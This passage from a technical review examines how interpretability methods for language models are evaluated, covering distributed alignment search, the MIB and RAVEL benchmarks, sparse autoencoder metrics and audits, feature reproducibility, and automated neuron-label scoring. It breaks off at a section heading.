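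The carry doesn't have to be stored in particular neurons. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show why with a tiny network that computes "A and B". Its two hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the units add up to more than 1.8. On the input (0, 1), it correctly answers "false". Copying in the first unit's value from a run on (1, 1) should have the same effect as changing A to 1, which would make the answer "true". But the units are then 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The swap fails because each unit mixes both inputs. If the experimenter rotates the activations back by 20 degrees before swapping, each coordinate equals one input and every swap works.

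Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in the same paper, learns such a rotation. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a place in the network and the number of dimensions to swap. DAS starts with random directions, performs many interchange interventions, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The researcher then reports the IIA, which measures how often they match. DAS is therefore scored on the quantity it optimises, like Zhou and Shah's search over word orderings.

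Researchers therefore compute IIA on pairs that DAS did not train on, which catches directions that fit only the training examples. The strictest tests hold out whole categories. For instance, the names and objects in MIB's private test set for the IOI task are all new. But held-out data can't show whether the swap used the network's normal mechanism for producing the answer, because a swap that works another way may work just as well on new examples.

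An IIA of 100% also can't show that the algorithm describes the network at the right level. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to decide whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a subspace for the variable "the first word implies the second" with an IIA of 100%. On closer analysis, this subspace split into two parts, one for the identity of each word, so the network was storing the two words there rather than the relation between them. A second network, which tested whether two pairs of objects were both equal or both unequal, also had an IIA of 100%, but its variables for equality did not split in this way.

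### Results on the MIB benchmark

MIB compares DAS with methods that pick dimensions instead of learning new ones. Masking learns which dimensions to swap, choosing among the raw dimensions, the principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), or the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The crudest method swaps the whole vector. Masking and DAS both train on the metric later used to score them.

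One task uses multiple-choice science questions from the easier part of ARC, a dataset of school exam questions. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Mueller and colleagues can test the position and letter variables separately by changing the order of the options and the letters that label them. The table gives the IIA for Gemma-2, in percent.

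| Method | Answer letter, mean over layers | Answer letter, best layer | Position, mean over layers | Position, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 | 94 | 76 | 88 |
| Masking, raw dimensions | 82 | 99 | 63 | 80 |
| Masking, principal components | 78 | 98 | 64 | 81 |
| Masking, autoencoder latents | 70 | 89 | 54 | 70 |
| Whole vector | 63 | 100 | 43 | 74 |

For the answer letter, DAS beats masking of raw dimensions by 88 to 82 on average across layers but loses by 94 to 99 at the best layer. Swapping the whole vector ranks last on average but first at the best layer, probably because the vector at one position in some layer determines which letter the model will output, so copying all of it copies the answer. A score of 100 then identifies a layer and a position but doesn't show which part of the vector matters. Averaging over layers, however, penalises a method for failing at layers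 where the variable may not exist. For the position variable, DAS leads on both measures.

No method did well on the carry digit. In Gemma-2, every method averaged between 29 and 33, which Mueller and colleagues regard as chance. In Llama-3.1, DAS averaged 54 and reached 65 at its best layer. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the models differ because only Llama-3.1 reads a multi-digit number as a single unit. The scores don't show whether the models have no carry variable or represent one in a form that none of these methods can find.

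### Changing one attribute and keeping the rest

A swap can change the intended concept but also damage others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset to test for this, covering 3,552 cities along with verbs, occupations, physical objects and Nobel laureates. Suppose a direction is claimed to encode a city's continent. If the experimenter copies its value from a sentence about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of", the model should output "Asia". After the same swap in "People in Paris speak", it should still output "French".

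For an attribute A, such as the continent, there are three scores:

Cause(A) = share of prompts about A for which the answer changes to the other city's value

Isolate(A) = share of prompts about another attribute for which the answer stays the same, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle(A) = (Cause(A) + Isolate(A)) / 2

The average hides the difference between very different edits.

| Edit | Cause | Isolate | Disentangle |
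|---|---|---|---|
| Turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Works on half the prompts of each kind | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Changes only the continent, every time | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A Disentangle score of 0.5 is therefore no achievement, and 0.6 is much closer to useless than it sounds. Multiplying the two scores would give both of the first two edits 0. MIB uses a version of RAVEL in which half the tests require a change and half require none, so its IIA behaves the same way. Swapping the whole vector on MIB's version gave average scores between 45 and 53.

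Perfect scores may also be impossible. A city's country determines its continent, so if a swap makes a model place Paris in Japan, the model might reasonably place it in Asia too. Isolate would count this as an error. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may not be separable in a given model, and treat such failures as information about how the model organises its knowledge. A low score may therefore be the correct result for a method that describes the model accurately.

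The same paper introduced a version of DAS that trains on several causal criteria at once, and this version came first on RAVEL. The result shows that directions with these properties exist and that gradient descent can find them, but it is weaker evidence that the method would do best on a test it was not built for. *SAEBench*, a benchmark for autoencoders, has since adopted RAVEL's scores.

### Swaps that create a new route

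Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can produce exactly the predicted output without touching the variable the network uses. Their simplest example has three hidden units and just returns its input:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

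Suppose we now copy the value along the direction halfway between the first two units from a run on 5 into a run on 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in a run on 5. The swap would work for any pair of inputs, so held-out data would not reveal the problem. The third unit still holds 1, and the output changed only because the swap activated the dormant unit, which is never active in a normal run. It did this using the difference between the two inputs in the disconnected unit.

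Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 on the IOI task. The variable is whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence, and a swap that reverses it should make the model predict the wrong name. They measured how much the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell, as a share of its original value. A fall above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average. They also counted how often the model predicted the wrong name after the swap.

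| What the experimenter copies | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in that residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying all of the MLP's activations did not reduce the model's preference for the right name, but copying them along one direction removed almost half of it. Most of this effect disappeared when the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output was removed. Such parts are easy to find because the MLP compresses 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues consider the direction in the residual stream (the running total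 of all the components' outputs) genuine. It fits what Wang and colleagues had already found about the circuit, and further experiments on the mechanism supported it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that removing the disconnected part is a bad test. Even the third unit of the toy network fails it. Part of that unit's direction is disconnected, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. They calculate that without this part, the swap from 5 into 1 raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

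Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues get 20% because they leave it short. The illusory direction, also left short, keeps 40% of its effect, so it scores better than the genuine one. If the experimenter restores each direction to its original length, both swaps give 5 again, and both directions pass the test. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the genuine direction look worse, but rescaling makes it look better. Their conclusion still holds, since neither version of the test picks out the genuine direction. However, the toy network is an extreme case because it has only one output, so every direction leaves the same remainder. In an MLP with 768 outputs, different directions can leave different remainders, which gives the test more information for distinguishing them.

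Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", because the toy network can equally be described as computing x − x + x, with two routes that normally cancel. The swap then reveals one of these routes. Makelov and colleagues note that the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary in the toy network. But they find the cancelling description implausible in GPT-2, because it would require almost every MLP between two communicating components to contain a pair of perfectly cancelling routes.

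The two groups also read the GPT-2 result differently because they prefer different metrics. Wu and colleagues take an IIA of about 4% to mean that DAS found nothing in the MLP, so there is no illusion to explain. They point out that the logit measure can show a 50% fall when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, which changes no prediction. Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit measure in their original paper. They argued that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three components that each removed half the logit difference would together reverse the prediction.

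Wu and colleagues' own experiments give some support to the second view. They ran DAS separately on each attention head of the most important layer, and every head had an IIA of 0%, including two that Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying this information. The layer's combined attention output had an IIA of 48%. So neither an IIA near zero, as in these heads, nor a perfect IIA, as in the toy network, is enough to determine whether a component makes a real contribution.

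They have a stronger case against another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall, which trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. A direction trained this way only has to make the model give one particular answer. Many directions could probably do that, but few would work for other facts.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS is limited to rotations, so it assumes that a concept occupies a flat subspace of the activations, which the definition of IIA doesn't require. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allow the map from activations to concepts to be any reversible function. They prove that the test then becomes uninformative, because under fairly weak conditions any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The most important conditions are that no layer loses information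 about the input, and that each layer has some activation that would produce each possible output. A flexible enough map can then implement the algorithm in the network's place. It recovers the input from the activations, computes the algorithm's variables, and chooses new activations that lead to the required answer.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some, using the IOI task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their most flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% even on untrained models with random parameters. Rotations came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and during training their scores roughly followed the model's ability to do the task. This favours rotations, but they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may perform part of the computation.

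A difference between layers also disappeared with more flexible maps. In a small network that compares pairs of objects, locating the equality variables with rotations worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third. Non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in all three.

In practice, the maps could not fit everything. One of the three algorithms for that small network stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, and Sutter and colleagues attribute this to their non-linear map being too small. The maps for the IOI task worked on new sentences but failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Holding out names is therefore a useful safeguard, since it revealed a failure that an ordinary test set had missed, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will always work.

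Researchers could use only linear maps. This restriction may exclude little, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But most searches have used linear tools, which would miss such a variable, and small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have non-linear representations.

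The question became practical in the 2025 shared task based on MIB, where the only team to enter the causal-variable track submitted two non-linear extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a simple squashing function, and the other adds a small neural network during training. Arad and colleagues report these average IIAs for Llama-3.1:

| Variable | DAS | Squashing function | Added network |
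|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| City's country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| City's language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Carry digit | 54 | 53 | not reported |

Given Sutter and colleagues' result, the large gains on cities have two possible explanations. The new methods may have found variables that rotations miss, or the maps may have learned to produce the right answers themselves. Two details are slight evidence against the second explanation. The added network is more flexible than the squashing function but did no better on cities, and the squashing function did not help with the carry digit, where a map that supplied its own answers could have raised the score most. Arad and colleagues still ask for more controls before concluding that the variables are in the model. One such control would be to train the same maps on a copy of Llama-3.1 with random parameters, since any gain that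 also appeared there would have to come from the maps.

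## Scoring sparse autoencoders with proxy metrics

Unlike distributed alignment search, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to name a concept to look for in advance. But nobody has a list of the model's real features to check the autoencoder's latents against, so researchers have mostly relied on reconstruction and sparsity, the two things that training optimises.

### The training objective

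For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The first line is the encoder. It turns x into a much longer list h, with one number for each latent, and ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has its own direction, a column of W_D, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to how active the latents are. The result, x̂, is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise

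loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |h_j|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Ideally the penalty would count the active latents, a number called L0, but a count changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. The usual penalty adds up the sizes of the activations. Training also holds each decoder direction to length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking its activations and lengthening the directions. Newer designs such as TopK have no penalty and keep only the k most active latents for each input.

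The most common score for reconstruction is

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. The denominator is the same for every autoencoder tested on the same activations, so explained variance ranks them exactly as the first term of the loss does. L0 is the quantity that the second term approximates. Comparing two designs on explained variance and L0 therefore shows which one optimises the objective better, and leaves open whether the objective leads to the right features.

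Loss recovered measures the effect on the language model instead. The experimenter replaces the activations with their reconstructions, lets the model finish, and computes

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the intact model's error in predicting the next word, H* is its error with the reconstructions, and H₀ is its error with zeros in place of the activations. Suppose these are 3.0, 3.5 and 13.0. The score is then 0.95, even though an increase of 0.5 in this error means that the model's probability for the correct word has typically fallen by 39%. The score is high because zeros damage the model so badly. If the experimenter used average activations instead of zeros and the error was only 8.0, the same autoencoder would score 0.90.

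A sparse autoencoder could score perfectly on both reconstruction and sparsity and still reveal nothing about the model. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical autoencoder with unlimited latents, only one of which is active at a time. It could store each activation in its own latent and reconstruct them all perfectly.

### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that the sparsity penalty can also favour worse features in a dictionary of ordinary size. Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". A dictionary with a latent for each would need two active latents whenever "short" appears. The autoencoder can produce the same reconstruction with only one by adding the "starts with S" direction to the decoder direction of the "short" latent and leaving the "starts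 with S" latent inactive on that word. Someone who looks at the "starts with S" latent will see it respond to "sun", "snake" and "seven" and will probably not notice that it misses "short".

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and they prove that it lowers the loss whenever one feature implies another. In their toy model, the general feature is present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. With separate latents for the two features, an average of 2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.20 = 0.30 latents are active per input. Absorption reduces this to 1 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.20 = 0.25, and both versions reconstruct every input perfectly. The proof lets the combined decoder direction grow longer than 1, which standard training does not allow. At length 1, the specific latent has to be √2 times as active, so absorption lowers the usual sparsity penalty only from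 0.30 to about 0.27.

They found the same thing in a published autoencoder for Gemma-2. Latent 6510 was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, was active instead. Ablating latent 1085 on this word reduced the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other latent. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085's direction, so the model was getting the first letter from a latent that would naturally be labelled "short".

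Among the autoencoders tested, the wider and sparser ones had more absorption. Wider dictionaries usually reconstruct better, so a researcher who chooses an autoencoder by the standard scores can end up with less reliable latents. How much this matters depends on the use. The information is still in the dictionary, but someone relying on one latent to detect, say, deceptive behaviour would miss the cases that other latents had absorbed.

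### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most papers on new autoencoders reported little beyond reconstruction and sparsity. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. One is loss recovered, and another measures absorption as the share of a first letter's representation that comes from latents other than the main ones. The benchmark also includes a score for labels written by a language model, a test of whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology from a model, and RAVEL. The other three metrics use labelled texts.

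Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept, such as a text being in French. The experimenter runs the texts through the encoder, averages each latent over the words of a text, and picks the k latents whose averages differ most between French and other texts. A simple classifier then learns to recognise French from those k numbers. The score is its accuracy on new texts, averaged over 35 such tasks from five datasets. The test doesn't use the decoder, so the directions in W_D could be completely wrong without affecting the score.

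Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether ablating a few latents can remove one concept and leave another intact. The experimenter trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier learns to rely partly on gender. The experimenter then ablates the N latents most associated with gender and tests the classifier on a balanced set of people:

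SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

A_biased and A_ablated are the classifier's accuracies before and after the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier that learned the professions directly. If these are 0.62, 0.80 and 0.92, the ablation closes 0.18 of the 0.30 gap, and the score is 0.6.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) works with several classes at once, such as five professions. The experimenter trains one classifier per profession, finds the N latents that matter most to the classifier for accountants, and ablates them:

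TPP = (average fall in accuracy for the targeted class) − (average fall for the other classes)

If accuracy falls by 0.20 for accountants and by 0.02 for the other professions, the contribution to the score is 0.18. (The formula printed in *SAEBench* has the signs the other way round, which would make good scores negative.)

Results on these metrics often contradicted results on the standard ones. The clearest case was the Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries so that the first few thousand latents have to reconstruct the activations on their own before the rest add detail. It reconstructed worse than TopK at the same sparsity, but at commonly used sparsity levels it did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. For every design, enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered but made absorption worse, though only slightly for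 Matryoshka.

### Five runs on one autoencoder

A benchmark that overturns the usual ranking should itself be checked. David Chanin, who led the absorption study and helped build SAEBench, audited six of its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). One was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin first ran each metric five times on a single Gemma-2 autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed of the evaluation, so any difference between the scores was noise.

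| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Variation relative to mean | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, top 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, top 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, top 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

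The last column is how far apart two autoencoders must score, with one run each, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Both scores are noisy, so their difference has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score. The usual 95% test would multiply this by 1.96, but five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, which raises the multiplier to 2.78. For SCR with 500 latents,

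minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × 0.022 ≈ 0.086

Two autoencoders with scores of 0.35 and 0.42 could be equally good. For TPP with 50 latents, another would need to score nearly twice as high as this autoencoder to be reliably better.

These thresholds do not transfer well to other models. Chanin estimates that the noise differs by up to about a factor of two between autoencoders, but the paper's results show a wider range. For SCR with 500 latents, the standard deviation was 0.007 on a Llama autoencoder and 0.060 on one for GPT-2, which gives thresholds of about 0.03 and 0.24. The variation in TPP was 5.7% on Llama and 7.3% on GPT-2, compared with 23% before. Researchers would do better to rerun the metric on their own autoencoders than to use a threshold from the table.

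### Scores during training

Chanin trained four quite different autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and scored them at checkpoints during training. Two were Matryoshka and two used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. Scores for reconstruction and both kinds of probing improved steadily. TPP improved with 10 latents or fewer, but with 50 or more it declined in all four autoencoders. SCR with 10 latents declined in both BatchTopK autoencoders, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

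Chanin argues that these declines imply an absurd conclusion, that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. The analysis doesn't quite support this, because it excludes the untrained checkpoint and measures the trend only after the first 100 million tokens. An accurate metric might also fall during training, since training improves the loss and absorption shows that a better loss can come with worse features. The stronger evidence against TPP is that it rose with 10 latents and fell with 50 on the same autoencoders, so the two settings can't both be tracking the same quality.

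The checkpoints also showed how far the metrics agree. Across the four different autoencoders, the average rank correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44. Chanin then trained four similar Matryoshka autoencoders, which differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used, and the average fell to 0.08. Even the five-dataset probing rankings for 1 latent and for 10 had a correlation of −0.4. A single correlation means little because it compares rankings of only four autoencoders, but the average covers many pairs of scores.

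The low agreement might be because the four similar autoencoders were about equally good. To test this, Chanin trained each of them from three different seeds. Reconstruction error ranked them in the same order all three times, so they did differ in some respect. But only seven of the 34 scores distinguished them reliably, and four of those measured reconstruction or the share of latents in use. The other three were RAVEL's disentanglement score and two settings of 113-dataset probing. Nine scores, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents, ranked a different autoencoder first for each seed, which random rankings would do 38% of the time. Papers on new designs often compare autoencoders about as similar as these, and a single training run of each would usually not be enough to choose between them.

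### Autoencoders with known features

To test whether the metrics were valid, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders, each with 4,096 latents, on artificial activations built as sums of 16,384 known features. The autoencoders covered five designs, each at seven levels of sparsity.

Two scores measure how well an autoencoder recovered the known features. The direction score pairs each latent with a feature and averages how closely their directions match. The activity score measures whether latents are active on the right inputs. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with both scores.

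| Metric | Latents used | Correlation with direction score | Correlation with activity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

SCR with 500 latents tends to give better autoencoders lower scores (the correlation is −0.64). This is weaker evidence against SCR than it seems, because Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that their rankings broke down at 500 latents, and ablating that many removes an eighth of these small dictionaries but less than 1% of one with 65,000. However, the correlation was already negative (−0.31) at 50 latents, which is within the range they considered stable.

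SCR with 10 latents does much better, and its correlation of 0.65 compares well with probing. But it scored a perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Chanin built this oracle as an autoencoder with 4,096 of the true features as its decoder directions and their exact activity as its latents. The fixed number of ablations may partly explain the low score. The oracle stores the unwanted attribute in one or two latents, so at least eight of the ten that the test removes represent something else, and some of those may help with the intended task. Chanin did not test this explanation. On three variants of the artificial data, the correlation for SCR with 10 latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each variant had only five trained autoencoders.

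No TPP setting both tracked the direction score and improved during training. With 500 latents, TPP tracked the direction score fairly well but declined during training on Gemma-2. With 10 latents, it rose during training but had almost no correlation with the direction score.

The two measures of true quality also disagree, so even when every feature is known, an autoencoder's quality depends partly on which measure is chosen. As the number of active latents increases, direction scores stay high but activity scores mostly fall, because more latents are active when they should not be. Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either measure, which is lenient.

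Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The evidence against TPP is strong. The evidence against SCR with 10 latents is more mixed, but it ranks a perfect dictionary below a third of the imperfect ones, which makes it a poor target for optimisation. Matryoshka's advantage on SAEBench looks less certain without these two metrics, though it also did best on RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption, the last of which Chanin did not audit.

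The audit's main positive result is that probing over 113 datasets was the most reliable metric. It had the least noise between runs. Its scores differed among the four autoencoders by five to seven times as much as they fluctuated between checkpoints, compared with about three to four times for the five-dataset version. Chanin credits the larger number of datasets and a more careful way of fitting the classifiers. The evidence that the metric measures the right thing is indirect, because the test on artificial data replaced the 113 datasets with 92 artificial tasks. The metric also reached a ceiling in that test. With 16 latents, almost every autoencoder recognised single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

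### Similar scores from different latents

Even a reliable score describes the whole dictionary, but researchers usually want to make claims about individual latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether latents reappear in a second training run. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, but from different random starting values. They paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

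Separate runs shared only 42% of their latents on the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% on Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 latents. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries shared fewer latents, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK, although they usually reconstruct worse. Some latents that appeared in only one run still had labels that predicted their activity well, so an easily described latent may have arisen by chance in one run.

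Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report higher reproducibility in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, and a latent had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This does not contradict the 30% for Llama, because their dictionary was smaller and their criterion was easier to meet, since it compared only decoder directions. Ablating the reproducible latents damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than ablating four times as many unstable ones. They used four times as many because unstable latents are active less often.

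The unstable latents may also be less arbitrary than they look. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these latents lie in roughly the same region of activation space in every run, but that each run divides the region into different latents. However, the region's effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space, so two runs would overlap considerably by chance. The finding also doesn't help someone who wants to study one particular latent, because the individual latents still vary from run to run.

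*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared the scores and latents of autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with those of a reference trained on 500 million. Loss recovered and sparse probing scores were often close to the reference's even at 5 million tokens, and several other SAEBench scores, including absorption, did not improve steadily with more data. The latents were much further from the reference's. The table gives results for Gemma-2, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent.

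| Design | Training tokens | Both pairings choose the same partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU with penalty | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU with penalty | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The BatchTopK autoencoder trained on the least data shared only about one latent in 45 with the reference. Most of its latents had a recognisable partner, but their directions were too different to count as the same feature. In one moderately similar ReLU pair, the latent from the smaller run responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

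Some of the similarity in scores may come from metrics too noisy to detect a difference, as Chanin's audit suggests. The comparison also lacks a second reference, trained on 500 million tokens from another seed, to show how much of the mismatch comes from having less data and how much would occur anyway. The overlap between independent runs may be even lower than the table suggests. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the partners have the same position in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random values.

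## Scoring explanations written in words

Researchers have language models write the labels because 65,000 latents are too many to label by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, began with single neurons. They took passages on which a GPT-2 neuron was active and showed them to GPT-4, which wrote a short description such as "days of the week". Others soon applied the procedure to latents. A second language model then helps test the label.

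### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, the second model sees the label and a passage but not the activations. It predicts how active the latent is on each word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two simpler tests. In detection, a judge model reads whole passages and picks out those that fit the label. In fuzzing, the judge reads passages with some words marked and decides whether every marked word fits. If the label is about the tight end, a position in American football, the judge should accept a sentence with "tight end" marked and reject one about football coaches with "about" and "men" marked. Fuzzing is meant to be stricter, because a label that gives only the general topic of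 a passage can pass detection. The research group EleutherAI points out that detection is easier for the judge than simulation, so a small model can score many more passages.

### Which passages go into the test

Suppose a latent is active on every capital city, but most strongly on Paris. A labeller that sees only the strongest activations writes "Paris". Two quantities describe what is wrong with this label:

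precision = (passages that fit the label and activate the latent) / (passages that fit the label)

recall = (passages that fit the label and activate the latent) / (passages that activate the latent)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In this example, 100 of 1,000 passages mention a capital, including 10 that mention Paris, and 300 others mention some other place. The last two columns give the share of answers a perfect judge would get right in a detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages.

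| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Detection, strongest passages (all Paris) | Detection, any active passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Capital cities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Places | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

With the same latent, labels and judge, the label "Paris" gets a perfect score and beats "places" if the test uses only the passages that activate the latent most strongly. If the test draws from all the passages that activate the latent, "Paris" does little better than guessing and "places" beats it.

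Published detection scores differ in this way. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) draws its 50 active passages from ten bands of activation strength, while *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses the strongest ones. Another kind of test has a generative model write new passages from the label and checks whether the latent is active on them. This test can't expose a faulty label like "Paris" either, because all the new passages would be about Paris.

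The simulation score can also miss labels that are too broad, because it uses so few random passages. Bills and colleagues computed it on ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label will almost certainly get a perfect score despite being wrong about 2001.

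### Testing the best labels

Huang and colleagues tested how much this mattered for real labels. They sampled 300 of the GPT-2 XL labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8, a group of about 1,700 out of roughly 300,000. For each label, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the label.

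Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. A neuron labeled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence and active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Recall was low partly because any activation above zero counted as active, whereas Bills and colleagues had claimed only that labels scoring above 0.8 account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. The low precision is harder to explain this way. Across the 300 labels, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, though a weak correlation is less surprising when all the scores are between 0.8 and 1.

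They also trained simple classifiers to recognise a label's concept from several neurons at once. Classifiers using sixteen neurons whose labels were close in meaning to the concept had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for sixteen random neurons, so the labels helped little in finding a group of neurons that carried the concept.

A label can be accurate without describing anything the model uses the neuron for, so Huang and colleagues also ran interchange interventions. In their example, they replace the value of a neuron labelled "years" with its value from a run on another year while GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is". They found that neurons had little or no effect on the answers, even those with the most confident labels. The labels could still be right about when the neurons are active. Many neurons may carry the year together, in which case changing one would do nothing, just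 as the GPT-2 attention heads known to carry name information had no effect when Wu and colleagues swapped them one at a time.

### Two checks on the metrics

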